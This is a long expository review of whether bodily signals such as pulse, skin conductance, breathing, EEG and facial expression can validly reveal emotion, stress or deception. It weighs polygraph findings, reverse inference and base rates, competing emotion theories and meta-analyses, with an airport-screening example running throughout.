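# Inferring Emotion, Stress and Deception from Bodily Signals: Scientific Validity and Use in AI Decision Systems

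## What these systems measure and what they claim to infer

Physiological emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels from bodily measurements such as pulse, palm sweat, breathing rhythm or electrical activity at the scalp. The oldest related technology is the polygraph, or lie detector. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the US government, traces the polygraph to experiments in the 1910s and 1920s that found raised blood pressure in people while they lied. In newer systems, a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases) does the scoring instead of an examiner, and the sensor may be a smartwatch or a camera. Some of these systems estimate only how alert a person is, while others claim to detect lying or a plan to do harm.

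Bodily signals appeal to researchers because asking people how they feel interrupts them, and people may not answer candidly. Hagos, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *From Stress to Affect*, write that signals from wearable devices "provide objective, real-time indicators of affective state". *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) also argues that such signals are more reliable because people have less voluntary control over them. Both claims are partly right. A pulse reading gives evidence about the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate the heart, sweat glands, blood vessels and breathing largely without conscious control, and it does not depend on what the person reports. But the reading can have many causes, even if it is hard to fake.

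When an officer stops a traveller for questioning at an airport, a sensor might show a pulse well above the resting rate. The traveller may be afraid of the officer, guilty about something in the suitcase, angry at being suspected, or still recovering from a run to the gate.

### The signals and their other causes

An electrocardiogram (ECG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the voltage that each heartbeat produces. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example of what sets the heart rate. Without input from its nerves, the heart of a typical 40-year-old would beat every 600 milliseconds, or 100 times a minute. At rest, the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, which mobilises the body for effort, shortens that interval by 35 milliseconds. The parasympathetic branch, which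 supports rest and recovery, lengthens it by 280 milliseconds. The resulting interval is 845 milliseconds, or 71 beats a minute.

Suppose the traveller has the same resting figures but now has a pulse of 85, an interval of about 706 milliseconds. By the same arithmetic, the parasympathetic effect could have halved with no sympathetic change, or the sympathetic effect could have grown fivefold with no parasympathetic change. Both would produce the same pulse, so it is impossible to tell from the pulse which nerves were responsible, let alone what the traveller felt, if anything.

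Researchers also use heart rate variability, the variation in the interval from one beat to the next, to estimate the parasympathetic share, but it shifts with breathing. Quigley and colleagues name physical activity, posture, speaking and the sleep–wake cycle as the main confounders of both heart measures outside the laboratory. Speaking is a particular problem here because a person under questioning has to talk. Some antidepressants also alter the readings. *Heart rate variability measurement and influencing factors* (Damoun, Amekran and colleagues, 2024) adds alcohol, smoking, temperature and noise, and *Factors influencing heart rate variability* (Sammito, Thielmann and Böckelmann, 2024) adds a range of acute and chronic illnesses. Caffeine is another plausible influence. Quigley and colleagues advise laboratories to have volunteers abstain from it, but find little systematic evidence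 on how much it matters or for how long.

Most smartwatches take the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG). A light shines into the skin, and a detector measures how the returning light changes as blood volume rises and falls with each beat. PPG is convenient but much noisier than ECG. The two agree acceptably at rest but less well during movement. Skin colour affects the green light used in many wearables more than it affects infrared. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Diagnostics Using Photoplethysmography (PPG)* describes how the pressure of the device on the skin can also distort the waveform by partly closing the artery beneath.

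Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance as sweat fills the ducts of the sweat glands. Many stimuli affect it. In *Disturbances in Electrodermal Activity Recordings Due to Different Noises in the Environment*, Bari, Aldosky and colleagues (2024) played five-second sounds to 40 healthy adults, from an electric fan at 70 decibels to an ambulance siren at 90. Every sound produced a response, and the response grew by roughly 1.2 microsiemens, a unit of conductance, for each extra 5 decibels. Each loudness level used a different kind of sound, so the experiment does not separate the effect of loudness from that of the kind of sound, but either effect would be present in an airport. Heat also affects EDA, and *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* reports that sweating often begins before a person notices any discomfort. *Rapid,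 Large, and Synchronous Sweat and Cardiovascular Responses Upon Minor Stimuli* found that even a hand clap or a deep breath sets off a large, rapid response in healthy people.

A belt or accelerometer on the chest tracks breathing from chest movement. Speech and exertion change breathing, and people can change it at will, which weakens the argument that bodily signals are beyond a person's control. A thermometer against the skin measures its temperature. *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* notes that skin temperature varies with the surroundings and physical activity as well as with acute stress. A camera can measure the width of the pupil. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort but also in the dark, and *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance* points out that brightness has often differed between pupil studies.

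Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's voltages at the scalp. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, describes it as a more direct measure of brain activity than methods that track blood flow, but less precise in locating that activity. Blinking and jaw clenching add voltages to the recording, and sleepiness and sedative drugs change the brain's rhythms.

Facial expression and voice are behaviours that people partly control. Software measures facial movements from video, or the pitch, loudness and timing of speech from a microphone. A cold or a noisy room changes the voice. Danyluck, Doyle and colleagues observe in *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony* (2026) that a furrowed brow can accompany anger, sadness, anxiety or concentration.

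### From arousal to intention

The least ambitious thing to infer is arousal, meaning how activated a person is. Psychologists often pair it with valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is, and treat the two as the axes of the circumplex model of affect. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* gives an example of each combination: excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, anxiety is unpleasant and high in arousal, contentment is pleasant and low in arousal, and lethargy is unpleasant and low in arousal.

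Even "arousal" has several meanings. *Evidence for domain-general arousal from semantic and neuroimaging meta-analyses* identified seven varieties in the research literature, each with its own mix of bodily measures. Sleep researchers tend to measure breathing, for example, while stress researchers tend to measure the heart. A person whose body is aroused also may not feel aroused. In *Neural sensitivity to the heartbeat is modulated by fluctuations in affective arousal*, volunteers rated how aroused they felt during spontaneous thought, and the ratings had no credible link to heart rate or to alpha power, a measure of one EEG rhythm. Two statistical methods gave conflicting results on whether the ratings were linked to heart rate variability. Provoking stronger arousal might well have produced a clearer link, but a system that reports felt arousal from bodily signals has to assume that a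 link exists.

Inferring valence takes more evidence than inferring arousal, because some of the best arousal signals, such as EDA, do not reliably separate pleasant from unpleasant activation. *Psychophysiological research in real-world environments* therefore recommends reading EDA alongside other signals or the person's own account. Inferring a specific emotion takes still more evidence. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so even perfect measurements of valence and arousal would not distinguish a frightened traveller from an angry one. The system needs a finer pattern that occurs with one emotion and not the other, and researchers have long disputed whether such patterns exist. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) also reports that emotion classification from speech becomes significantly less accurate as the number of categories grows.

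The kind of stress that matters to an employer or a doctor involves a person's judgement of what a situation demands. Danyluck and colleagues discuss a theory that distinguishes threat, where demands seem to exceed a person's resources, from challenge, where the resources seem sufficient. Under threat, the blood vessels' resistance rises and the heart's output falls or stays level, while under challenge output rises and resistance falls. This distinction adds precision, but it applies only to people actively engaged in a task that matters to them, and heart rate alone is not enough to determine either output or resistance. Fatigue resembles low arousal, but the practical question is usually whether someone can still drive or work safely, which is a claim about performance. Self-report is a poor check on fatigue because, as Chandler notes, drowsy people may not notice that they are drowsy.

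Deception is a mismatch between what a person says and what they believe, not a feeling, and skin sensors record neither the words nor the belief. Inferring deception from bodily signals therefore assumes that lying reliably produces some mental state, that this state reliably changes the body, and that nothing else in the interview has the same effect. The National Research Council found that the polygraph's measures may reflect stress, fear, guilt, anger, excitement or anxiety about detection, and that no physiological response is unique to deception.

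Inferring intention also requires predicting what someone will do. The National Research Council examined this problem in polygraph tests of job applicants, where examiners use evidence of past conduct, such as illegal drug use, to judge whether someone will later reveal secrets. It found neither an explicit and plausible theory connecting the two nor appropriate evidence of a connection. An officer who infers a hostile plan from a traveller's pulse needs a similar theory, in addition to every assumption about the pulse itself.

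### The chain from state to decision

In a working system, an inner state changes the body and a sensor records the change as a signal. Researchers label a collection of these recordings, a classifier learns to predict the labels, and someone acts on its prediction about a new person.

The label deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Seismocardiography for Emotion Recognition* (Rahmani, Berkvens and Weyn, 2024) describes a common method: volunteers watch video clips while sensors record their bodies, they rate their own valence and arousal, and a model learns to map the recordings to the ratings. The paper calls the connection between experience and signal an "assumed link". When such a model returns "high arousal" for the traveller, the output means that the recording resembles those of volunteers who reported high arousal while watching a video clip, with no officer in front of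 them.

The last step is deciding how to act on the result. A classifier or a polygraph chart typically yields a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before, for example, an officer opens a suitcase. The National Research Council calls such thresholds policy choices, and reports little awareness of the concept among the agencies that use polygraphs. Often someone must also infer conduct from the mental state, and an anxious traveler is not necessarily smuggling anything.

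### Reverse inference

Laboratory studies mostly run from state to signal. An experimenter frightens volunteers and measures what their hearts do. A deployed system has to run the other way, from the signal back to the state that might have caused it, and this is reverse inference. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

The left side is the probability that the person is in the state, given the signal. It equals the probability of the signal in people who are in that state, multiplied by how common the state is and divided by how common the signal is from any cause. Even if fear raises the pulse nearly every time, so that P(signal | state) is close to 1, the traveller's fast pulse is weak evidence of fear if anger, guilt and running also produce fast pulses, because they all add to the denominator.

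Comparing two explanations makes the difficulty plainer, since the denominator cancels:

P(guilt | pulse) / P(anger | pulse) = [P(pulse | guilt) / P(pulse | anger)] × [P(guilt) / P(anger)]

If guilt and anger at being suspected raise the pulse equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1. The measurement then leaves the officer's odds of guilt versus anger unchanged, and a more accurate pulse sensor would not change them either.

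P(state) also depends on the setting, as *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* stresses for brain imaging experiments. For example, questioning by an officer probably makes fear more common among both innocent and guilty travellers. The National Research Council also suggests that truthful people who believe the examiner suspects them may react more strongly to questions about the offence, as liars are expected to.

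Better measurement can rule out some explanations for a traveller's raised pulse. A motion sensor could show whether the traveller had just run to the gate, and comparing the pulse with the traveller's own resting rate would remove some of the differences between people. Danyluck and colleagues recommend combining several signals with context, behaviour and self-report. They also say that nobody has clearly established a bodily response that identifies one psychological process in every context. Chandler reports that machine learning has succeeded on constrained tasks, such as using brain data to identify which of several classes of object a person is seeing. The officer has no such short list of possible answers. The officer must also judge one traveller using a correlation found in a group, and a pattern that holds on average may not hold for that person.

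### How to judge a test

A test is reliable if the same person, tested again in the same way, gets the same result. A chest strap that reads 85 beats a minute on every attempt is reliable, and it would be just as reliable if the number were labelled a "guilt score". A test therefore also needs validity, and the National Research Council distinguishes two kinds. Criterion validity, or accuracy, is how well the results match the facts the test is meant to detect. Construct validity is whether the test measures what it is named after. Establishing it requires a theory of how the test works and evidence for each step. Accuracy figures alone apply only to the people and settings already tested, which seldom include real spies or terrorists.

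A test's accuracy can be measured only after someone defines what counts as a correct answer. Among the first 2,000 people in a polygraph screening programme at the US Department of Energy, 85 showed a "significant response" and then admitted minor security lapses. If the programme was meant to detect serious breaches, all 85 were false positives, assuming they hid nothing worse. If it was meant to detect any lapse, all 85 were correctly flagged, but the test missed the many employees with similar lapses who passed. The Council saw no stable agreement on which target applied.

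With the target settled, every result falls into one of four groups:

| | State present | State absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | *a* (true positives) | *b* (false positives) |
| Test clears the person | *c* (false negatives) | *d* (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, *a*/(*a* + *c*). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, *d*/(*b* + *d*). Moving a test's threshold raises one and lowers the other. In one of the Council's illustrations, a lenient threshold catches 50 percent of deceivers and wrongly flags 12 percent of truthful people, while a stricter threshold on the same test catches 88 percent and wrongly flags 50 percent. Psychophysiologists also use "specificity" to mean the degree to which a response pattern occurs with one state and not with others.

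The base rate is how common the state is among everyone tested, (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it is the figure that matters most to a traveller whom the system has just flagged. It is Bayes' rule again, with the flag in place of the signal:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

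The second term in the denominator represents the false alarms. When the state is rare, that term can be much larger than the first, and most of the people flagged will not be in that state, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity both look high.

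## Whether emotions have distinct bodily and facial patterns

The dispute over whether anger and fear change the body differently goes back to William James, who proposed in 1884 that the feeling in an emotion is the perception of bodily changes. Friedman (2010), in *Feelings and the body*, traces one tenet of that theory, that basic emotions have distinct physiological patterns, through to modern experiments. James's own position was looser than that tenet. According to Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, James thought bodily responses were almost infinitely varied and expected the symptoms of one emotion to differ from person to person. He also held that anger in different people is similar enough in function to share a name.

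Kreibig explains that the autonomic nervous system has separate pathways to each organ and that the body can engage them selectively. Distinct patterns are therefore possible, contrary to the physiologist Walter Cannon's objection that the system was too slow and too crude to produce one for each emotion. This does not show that anger, fear and sadness each have their own pattern.

### What each theory predicts

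The most confident claim that emotions have distinct bodily and facial patterns comes from basic emotion theory. Its best-known proponent, Paul Ekman, argued that a small set of emotions is universal among humans. *A Call for Conceptual Clarity* summarises the position as the view that each has an innate facial expression and physiological pattern. The usual argument for this is evolutionary. The psychologist Gerhard Stemmler, whose work Kreibig reviews, reasons that emotions serve different goals, such as escaping or attacking, and that the body must prepare differently for each. This preparation starts before any movement, and physiologists have recorded it even in paralysed animals.

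The theory allows some variation. Anger, for example, is a family that includes annoyance and frustration, and its members need only share a recognisable core. Robert Levenson defends a weaker version, in which a strong enough provocation should produce a distinct pattern, though its details may depend on the method used. He argues that laboratory stimuli such as photographs are often too mild to produce the pattern.

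Appraisal theory, which Klaus Scherer did much to develop, starts from how a person evaluates an event, including whether it is unexpected, whether it blocks something the person wants, and whether the person can do anything about it. According to the theory, each evaluation affects the body in its own way, and these effects combine into the overall pattern. Two people who are both angry about a cancelled flight might then show different patterns if only one believes that complaining will help. *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* describes a questionnaire by Scherer and colleagues that divides emotion into feelings, bodily reactions, expressions, tendencies to act, and appraisals. Respondents report which features they associate with an emotion word, so their answers are evidence about the word's meaning, not about what happens in the body.

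According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, anger has no bodily core. The body prepares for whatever action the situation seems to require, and the brain interprets the resulting changes using learned concepts such as "anger". People shout, cry, smile or freeze in anger, and each of these responses makes different demands on the heart and lungs. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a 2026 statement of the theory, describes an episode of fear as one instance from a varied population of fears. The theory does not claim that valence and arousal capture every important difference between emotions, though critics sometimes take Barrett to be reducing emotions to those two dimensions.

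In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) turned the dispute into predictions about specificity (how much bodily changes differ between emotions) and consistency (how similar they are across episodes of the same emotion). The table adds Scherer's theory to their scheme.

| Theory | Across episodes of one emotion | Between emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion theory, strong version (Ekman) | Similar changes in a predicted direction | A distinct pattern for each |
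| Basic emotion theory, weaker version (Levenson) | Similar changes if the emotion is strong, with more variation between methods | A distinct pattern for each |
| Appraisal theory (Scherer) | Similar changes where people appraise the event alike | Patterns differ as much as the appraisals do |
| Theory of constructed emotion (Barrett) | Large variation that follows the needs of the situation | Overlapping changes; any distinct average is a statistical summary |

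Siegel and colleagues complain that researchers have protected the first two positions from refutation by attributing every inconsistent result to noise or weak methods. The complaint is fair, but their own hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it allows for an emotion to have no distinct pattern, or to have one that individual episodes vary widely around. The best evidence for deciding between the theories is therefore how much episodes of the same emotion vary, and whether anything systematic explains the variation.

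### Kreibig's case for specificity

Kreibig searched psychological and medical databases for experiments that provoked an emotion in healthy people and recorded their bodily responses. Kreibig sorted the resulting 134 publications into 16 emotions using the experimenters' labels and a dictionary of synonyms. For each emotion and each measure, the review gives the "modal" response, which is the direction of change that most studies reported, provided at least three agreed.

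In a typical anger experiment, someone harasses the volunteers or asks them to relive an infuriating event. The volunteers' heart rate, blood pressure and blood vessel resistance rise, and they breathe faster. To provoke anxiety, researchers usually threaten volunteers with an electric shock or tell them to prepare a speech. The volunteers' hearts also speed up, they sweat more, and their breathing becomes faster and shallower.

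The two descriptions overlap a good deal, as Kreibig acknowledges. They are also hard to compare, because researchers have concentrated on measures such as vascular resistance for anger and on breathing for anxiety. The review therefore lacks the comparison that would be most useful to an officer trying to distinguish an angry traveller from an anxious one.

Kreibig's argument for specificity depends on dividing emotions into subtypes. When volunteers look at pictures of angry faces, their heart rate and skin conductance fall, whereas harassment raises both. Kreibig suggests that the volunteers are responding to a threat and are closer to fear than to anger. In an experiment by Stemmler and colleagues, anger that inclined people to approach left their heart rate unchanged, while anger that inclined them to withdraw lowered it. Anger directed at oneself goes with lower vascular resistance,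 and anger directed outward with higher. Averaging these subtypes together could hide real patterns, and after separating them Kreibig finds "considerable ANS [autonomic nervous system] response specificity".

Counting only the direction of each change gives a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 200. It also leaves out how far a measure rose and how much individuals differed. Two emotions can both increase heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, and a sensor would then need the sizes of the changes to tell them apart.

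### The 2018 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, from Barrett's own laboratory, did measure the size of the body's responses. It covers 202 studies published between 1950 and 2013, each of which provoked an emotion in healthy adults in a laboratory and compared the body's response with a resting baseline. The team extracted 739 results for anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and neutral conditions such as a dull film. They expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation, so a *d* of 0.5 means a rise of half a standard deviation. Their statistical model gave larger studies more weight and allowed for the several results that often came from one study.

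| Measure | Anger | Fear | Disgust | Happiness | Sadness | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.07* | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21* |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.57 | – | 0.37* | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.57 | 0.14* | – | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.21* |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | – | 0.47 | 0.41 | near 0* |
| Skin conductance responses | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15* |

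*An asterisk marks an average whose 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. A dash means fewer than four results.*

The body responds to emotion. Of the 35 combinations of emotion and measure with at least four results, 22 showed a reliable change from baseline. But the changes were similar across emotions. Skin conductance responses rose by about half a standard deviation in every emotion, and happiness and sadness produced nearly the same heart rate and breathing rate.

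The most promising contrast in the table is in diastolic blood pressure, the pressure between heartbeats, which rose in anger and barely changed in fear. Stemmler's earlier meta-analysis of fear and anger also found a difference in diastolic pressure. However, the confidence interval for fear (−0.31 to 0.60) is wide enough to include the average for anger.

Breathing rate also rose more in anger than in fear, on average. How much that average is worth depends on heterogeneity, the extent to which studies disagree by more than chance would explain. The six results for breathing rate in fear show how Siegel and colleagues calculated it. They began with *Q*, which adds up the squared differences between each result and the average, giving precise results more weight. If chance alone separated *k* results, *Q* would be about *k* − 1, or 5. It was 98.4. The remaining steps are:

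*H*² = *Q*/(*k* − 1) = 98.4/5 = 19.7

*I*² = (*H*² − 1)/*H*² = 18.7/19.7 = 95 percent

Roughly 95 percent of the variation among those results reflects real differences between the studies. This share is 90 percent for breathing in anger, 65 percent for heart rate in anger and 83 percent for heart rate in fear. But breathing rate in sadness showed no excess variation, and the share was below 30 percent in 19 of the 35 combinations.

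Siegel and colleagues then examined whether features of the studies explained the differences, including whether the volunteers were students, the mix of men and women, how the emotion was provoked, whether other people were present, and how rigorous the recording was. No group of these features accounted for more than 5 percent of the variance in any emotion. This counts against the idea that differences in laboratory method hide a common pattern, at least for the differences that published articles describe well enough to code. The strength of the volunteers' emotion, which matters most to Levenson's version, was among the hardest details to recover from the articles.

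#### Correcting for unpublished results

Journals prefer striking results, so a meta-analysis of published studies may overestimate the effects. According to the abstract, correcting for this reduced the estimates further. The full results are more mixed because the team used two correction methods, which gave conflicting estimates.

The method behind the abstract's statement recalculates the average effect on the assumption that studies with weak results are less likely to be published. When this bias was assumed to be severe, the average across all measures fell from 0.51 to 0.35 for anger, from 0.47 to 0.35 for fear, and from 0.30 to 0.14 for sadness, but the calculation does not establish that the bias is severe. The other method, trim and fill, adds hypothetical studies where there are gaps in the spread of results. It lowered the estimate for fear from 0.40 to 0.14 but raised the one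 for anger from 0.48 to 0.62. The true size of the average changes is therefore uncertain, possibly by a factor of two or more. Even a perfect correction would not settle whether emotions have distinct patterns, since two emotions can have large effects that are identical or small effects that differ.

#### What the meta-analysis cannot show

Most of the variation in the meta-analysis is between studies. For anger, 53 percent of the variance was between studies, 9 percent was between measures in the same study, and 38 percent was sampling error. Barrett's theory concerns variation between episodes, including episodes in the same person. Differences between study averages are only indirect evidence of that, and Siegel and colleagues concede that very few of the experiments varied the situation in enough detail to test whether bodily changes vary with it.

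Measuring every emotion against a resting baseline put all the results on the same scale, but it excluded direct comparisons, in which researchers frighten and anger the same people in the same session and compare the two responses. Those comparisons remove most of the differences between people and laboratories, so they are the most likely to detect a small but real difference between two emotions.

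### How two reviews of similar evidence disagree

Kreibig's review and the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues drew on much of the same literature, but they disagree partly because they summarized it differently. Kreibig asked whether most studies found a change in the same direction, while Siegel and colleagues asked how large the change was and how much it varied. If eight experiments find that anger raises the pulse, four slightly and four steeply, Kreibig's method would accurately record a consistent response, and a meta-analysis would accurately record substantial heterogeneity. A device that must classify one person from one reading requires information about the size and variability of the changes, because these determine how far the readings for different emotions overlap.

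Siegel and colleagues rightly object that Kreibig's review ignored sample sizes. They also object that it gave no quantitative definition of a modal response, which is not quite fair. Kreibig defines it as the response found in a majority of studies, with at least three in agreement, though that is a low bar.

The deeper disagreement is about subtypes. Suppose disgust at rotten food and disgust at an injury have different bodily patterns. Kreibig would count this as specificity that a broader category had hidden. Siegel and colleagues would count it as one emotion varying with its context, as their theory predicts. Heart measurements cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what the word "disgust" should cover. A researcher who keeps dividing an emotion until every group is uniform will also always end up with "specific" patterns, but these may only describe particular experiments.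 Subtypes would be more convincing if researchers defined them in advance and then found the predicted patterns in new data, in situations unlike the original ones.

The two readings have similar implications for the design of a detector. If approach-oriented anger and withdrawal-oriented anger affect the heart differently, the detector has to recognize both patterns, and it needs enough information about the situation to distinguish one of them from fear.

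Researchers also disagree about how to interpret earlier meta-analyses. Barrett, who takes one side of the dispute, reviews them in *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*. In Barrett's reading, a 2000 analysis of 22 studies found at best a difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Kreibig points out that the analysis included five negative emotions and only one positive one, which could have biased that comparison. In 2004 Stemmler compared 15 studies of fear and anger and concluded that the two emotions differ in several measures, including breathing and facial temperature but not heart rate. Barrett replies that Stemmler neglected the variation around the averages.

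### Patterns across several measures

Combinations of measures may support the case for distinct patterns better than any single row of the table does. Suppose pulse and breathing both rise by 0 to 20 percent in anger and in fear, but breathing rises more than pulse in anger and less in fear. Comparing the two measures would then reliably tell the emotions apart, even though either measure alone would be a poor guide. Kreibig notes that even researchers who find little difference in single variables usually accept that emotions might differ in such combinations.

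Testing whether emotions have distinct bodily patterns requires a classifier that uses all the measures together. In *Autonomic specificity of basic emotions*, Stephens, Christie and Friedman (2010) played emotional music and showed film clips to 49 undergraduates while recording heart rate variability, blood vessel activity, the timing of the heart's contractions and electrodermal activity. Their classifier assigned 44.6 percent of the recordings to the right condition. With six emotions and a neutral condition, guessing would have been right about 14 percent of the time. In *Multivariate pattern classification reveals autonomic and experiential representations of discrete emotions*, Kragel and Labar (2013) added breathing and stomach activity and classified fear, anger, sadness, surprise, contentment and amusement with 58.0 percent accuracy. Chance with six equally common emotions is about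 17 percent.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the body responds the same way to every emotion. In both experiments, the recordings contained information about which condition a person was in. They contained less than the person could have given by answering a question, since Kragel and Labar's classifier was right 88.2 percent of the time when it used the volunteers' own ratings.

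The classifiers may have learned to recognise the clips rather than the emotions. Experimenters choose a small number of clips for each emotion, and the clips differ in loudness, pace and suspense as well as in the feelings they provoke. A sudden noise raises skin conductance whatever the listener feels, and people may breathe in time with music. Stephens and colleagues describe the responses as specific to the stimulus and general across people. A fair test would train the classifier on some ways of provoking anger and test it on others, such as an insult.

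*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found that certain bodily states clustered in certain emotion trials. However, every volunteer saw the clips in the same order, and the paper acknowledges that this order or fatigue might have contributed to the result. The volunteers were also healthy older adults, most of them highly educated.

Siegel and colleagues also tested a classifier on the data from their meta-analysis. It sorted the average results of 241 experimental conditions into six categories and got 76 right, or 31.5 percent. That is well above the one in six expected from random guessing, but 75 of the conditions were anger, so a program that always answered "anger" would have scored only one fewer. The classifier failed, but this was not a strong test of the multivariate argument. The averages came from different laboratories with different equipment, and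 more than half of the values were missing, so the team had to estimate them from the rest. Subtle combinations of measures would be among the first things lost in that process.

#### What a successful classifier proves

Barrett and colleagues reply more generally that even a perfect classifier learns a pattern that is a statistical summary and that no actual person need show. Siegel and colleagues compare this pattern to the average American middle-class family, which had 3.13 members in 2014.

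In a hypothetical experiment, half of the angry volunteers have a pulse rise of 20 beats a minute with no change in sweating, and the other half sweat heavily with no change in pulse. The frightened volunteers show neither change. A classifier that looks for a rise in either signal would sort everyone correctly, even though the angry volunteers have no bodily state in common and none of them shows the average angry response, a rise of 10 beats with moderate sweating.

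So high accuracy does not show whether anger has a bodily essence, because a classifier would work equally well with or without a pattern shared by every angry person. To choose between the theories, researchers have to examine how tightly the individual recordings cluster. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* raises the related concern that researchers usually start with the emotion categories, select stimuli to separate them as well as possible, and then treat successful separation as evidence for the categories. Siegel and colleagues also ran clustering programs without emotion labels, and the resulting clusters had almost no relation to the emotions. They note that their data did not meet the assumptions of the main clustering method, which weakens that result.

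If anger has a distinct pattern, independent classifiers should find roughly the same one. Siegel and colleagues report that the patterns found by Stephens and colleagues and by Kragel and Labar do not match, although the experiments used the same stimuli and methods of provoking emotion. Only Kragel and Labar took measurements from the stomach, so the patterns could not have matched perfectly, but the mismatch still counts against treating either one as the signature of anger.

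A device can give the right answer under the conditions of the original experiment and still fail in a new setting. The classifier in the invented experiment above succeeded because the frightened people neither sweated nor had a faster pulse, but many frightened people at an airport would sweat and have a faster pulse. If all instances of an emotion shared a bodily pattern, a classifier could rely on it in a new setting. Without one, its accuracy depends on how closely the new situations resemble those in its training data, a problem that also affects classifiers built for wearables.

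### Faces

The same dispute extends to facial expressions. Basic emotion theory predicts a scowl in anger, a smile in happiness, a wrinkled nose in disgust and widened eyes in fear. Software that labels a scowling traveller "angry" relies on the reverse inference, from the expression to the emotion.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on how often people make the predicted face when they feel an emotion, how often they make it when they do not, and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations. Adults scowl roughly 30 percent of the time when they are angry. That is more often than chance, so scowling carries some information about anger. But a detector that looked for scowls would miss about seven angry people in ten and would also flag people who scowl because they are concentrating or confused.

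Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found lower figures in a meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion in about 13 percent of cases, or 23 percent when partial expressions were counted. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30 on average. Disgust produced its predicted face most reliably and surprise least. Laboratory emotions tend to be mild, and a volunteer alone with a screen has nobody to signal to. Stronger emotions in company might produce the expressions more often, but they might also give people more reason to hide what they feel.

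Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and colleagues reply that these studies test an outdated theory. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019) they argue that six emotions with six fixed faces capture only a fraction of what people express. They propose dozens of varieties of emotion, which blend into each other and appear in posture and voice as well as in the face. On this view, a low score for the standard scowl shows that the scowl describes angry behaviour poorly, but not how much information a fuller description would contain. This is a reasonable point, similar to the multivariate argument about the body. If they are right, software built around six fixed expressions also uses the wrong model.

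Their largest study, *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. One network labelled the facial expressions and others identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event. Each of the 16 expressions was associated with particular contexts, and about 70 percent of the structure of those associations was the same across 12 regions of the world.

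The scale makes it hard to argue that facial movements are arbitrary or purely local. But nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The network was trained on human judgements of faces, so "triumph" in its output means a face that raters would call triumphant. The study therefore links expressions to situations, and linking them to emotions requires assuming that people in the same situation tend to feel the same way. Someone who smiles at a wedding may be delighted, polite or posing for a photograph. An association can also be very reliable across millions of videos but too weak to identify what one person in one video feels.

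Cultural differences also complicate the labels. *The relational ground of emotion* cites research in which East Asian participants perceived the six Western categories as only four, and a study in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the standard "fear" face as threatening or aggressive. If a border system learned its labels from Western raters, it could apply their interpretation to travellers who use the expression differently. The EU AI Act's recitals cite such variation as a reason for concern about the scientific basis of emotion recognition.

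Context can nevertheless make a face more informative. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret, 2025) cites research suggesting that in several primate species, including humans, drawing back the lips in a movement similar to the human smile signals submission or appeasement during aggressive encounters. A traveller who smiles at a hostile officer may be following this pattern, in which case a system that labels the smile "happy" would be wrong.

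### The exchange of 2025 and the common ground

van Heijst and colleagues tried to end the argument by dividing the subject in two. In their terms, emotion is the body's regulatory response to an event, and feeling is the mind's representation of that response. Basic emotion theories mainly explain the former and Barrett's theory mainly explains the latter, so researchers could use both. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected the offer. They wrote that splitting emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings fundamentally misrepresents their theory. In reply, van Heijst and colleagues maintained that the two approaches complement each other, and added that evidence on the evolution of emotion is still limited on both sides.

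The proposed division is a useful warning about what sensors record. If "emotion" means only the bodily response, a device can detect an emotion without providing any information about how the person feels. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, note that experiments have found little evidence that bodily and reported responses change together. But even if emotion is purely bodily, researchers still have to show that the bodily responses fall into groups that match words such as "anger" and "fear", which is the question Siegel and colleagues tested.

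Some theorists doubt that they need the concept of emotion at all. *Author Reply* (2026) defends a theory that explains most of what people call emotions as ordinary cycles of pursuing goals, against commentators who resist its conclusion that the concept should be abandoned. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026) lists whether emotions are discrete categories or vary along continuous dimensions among the field's enduring debates.

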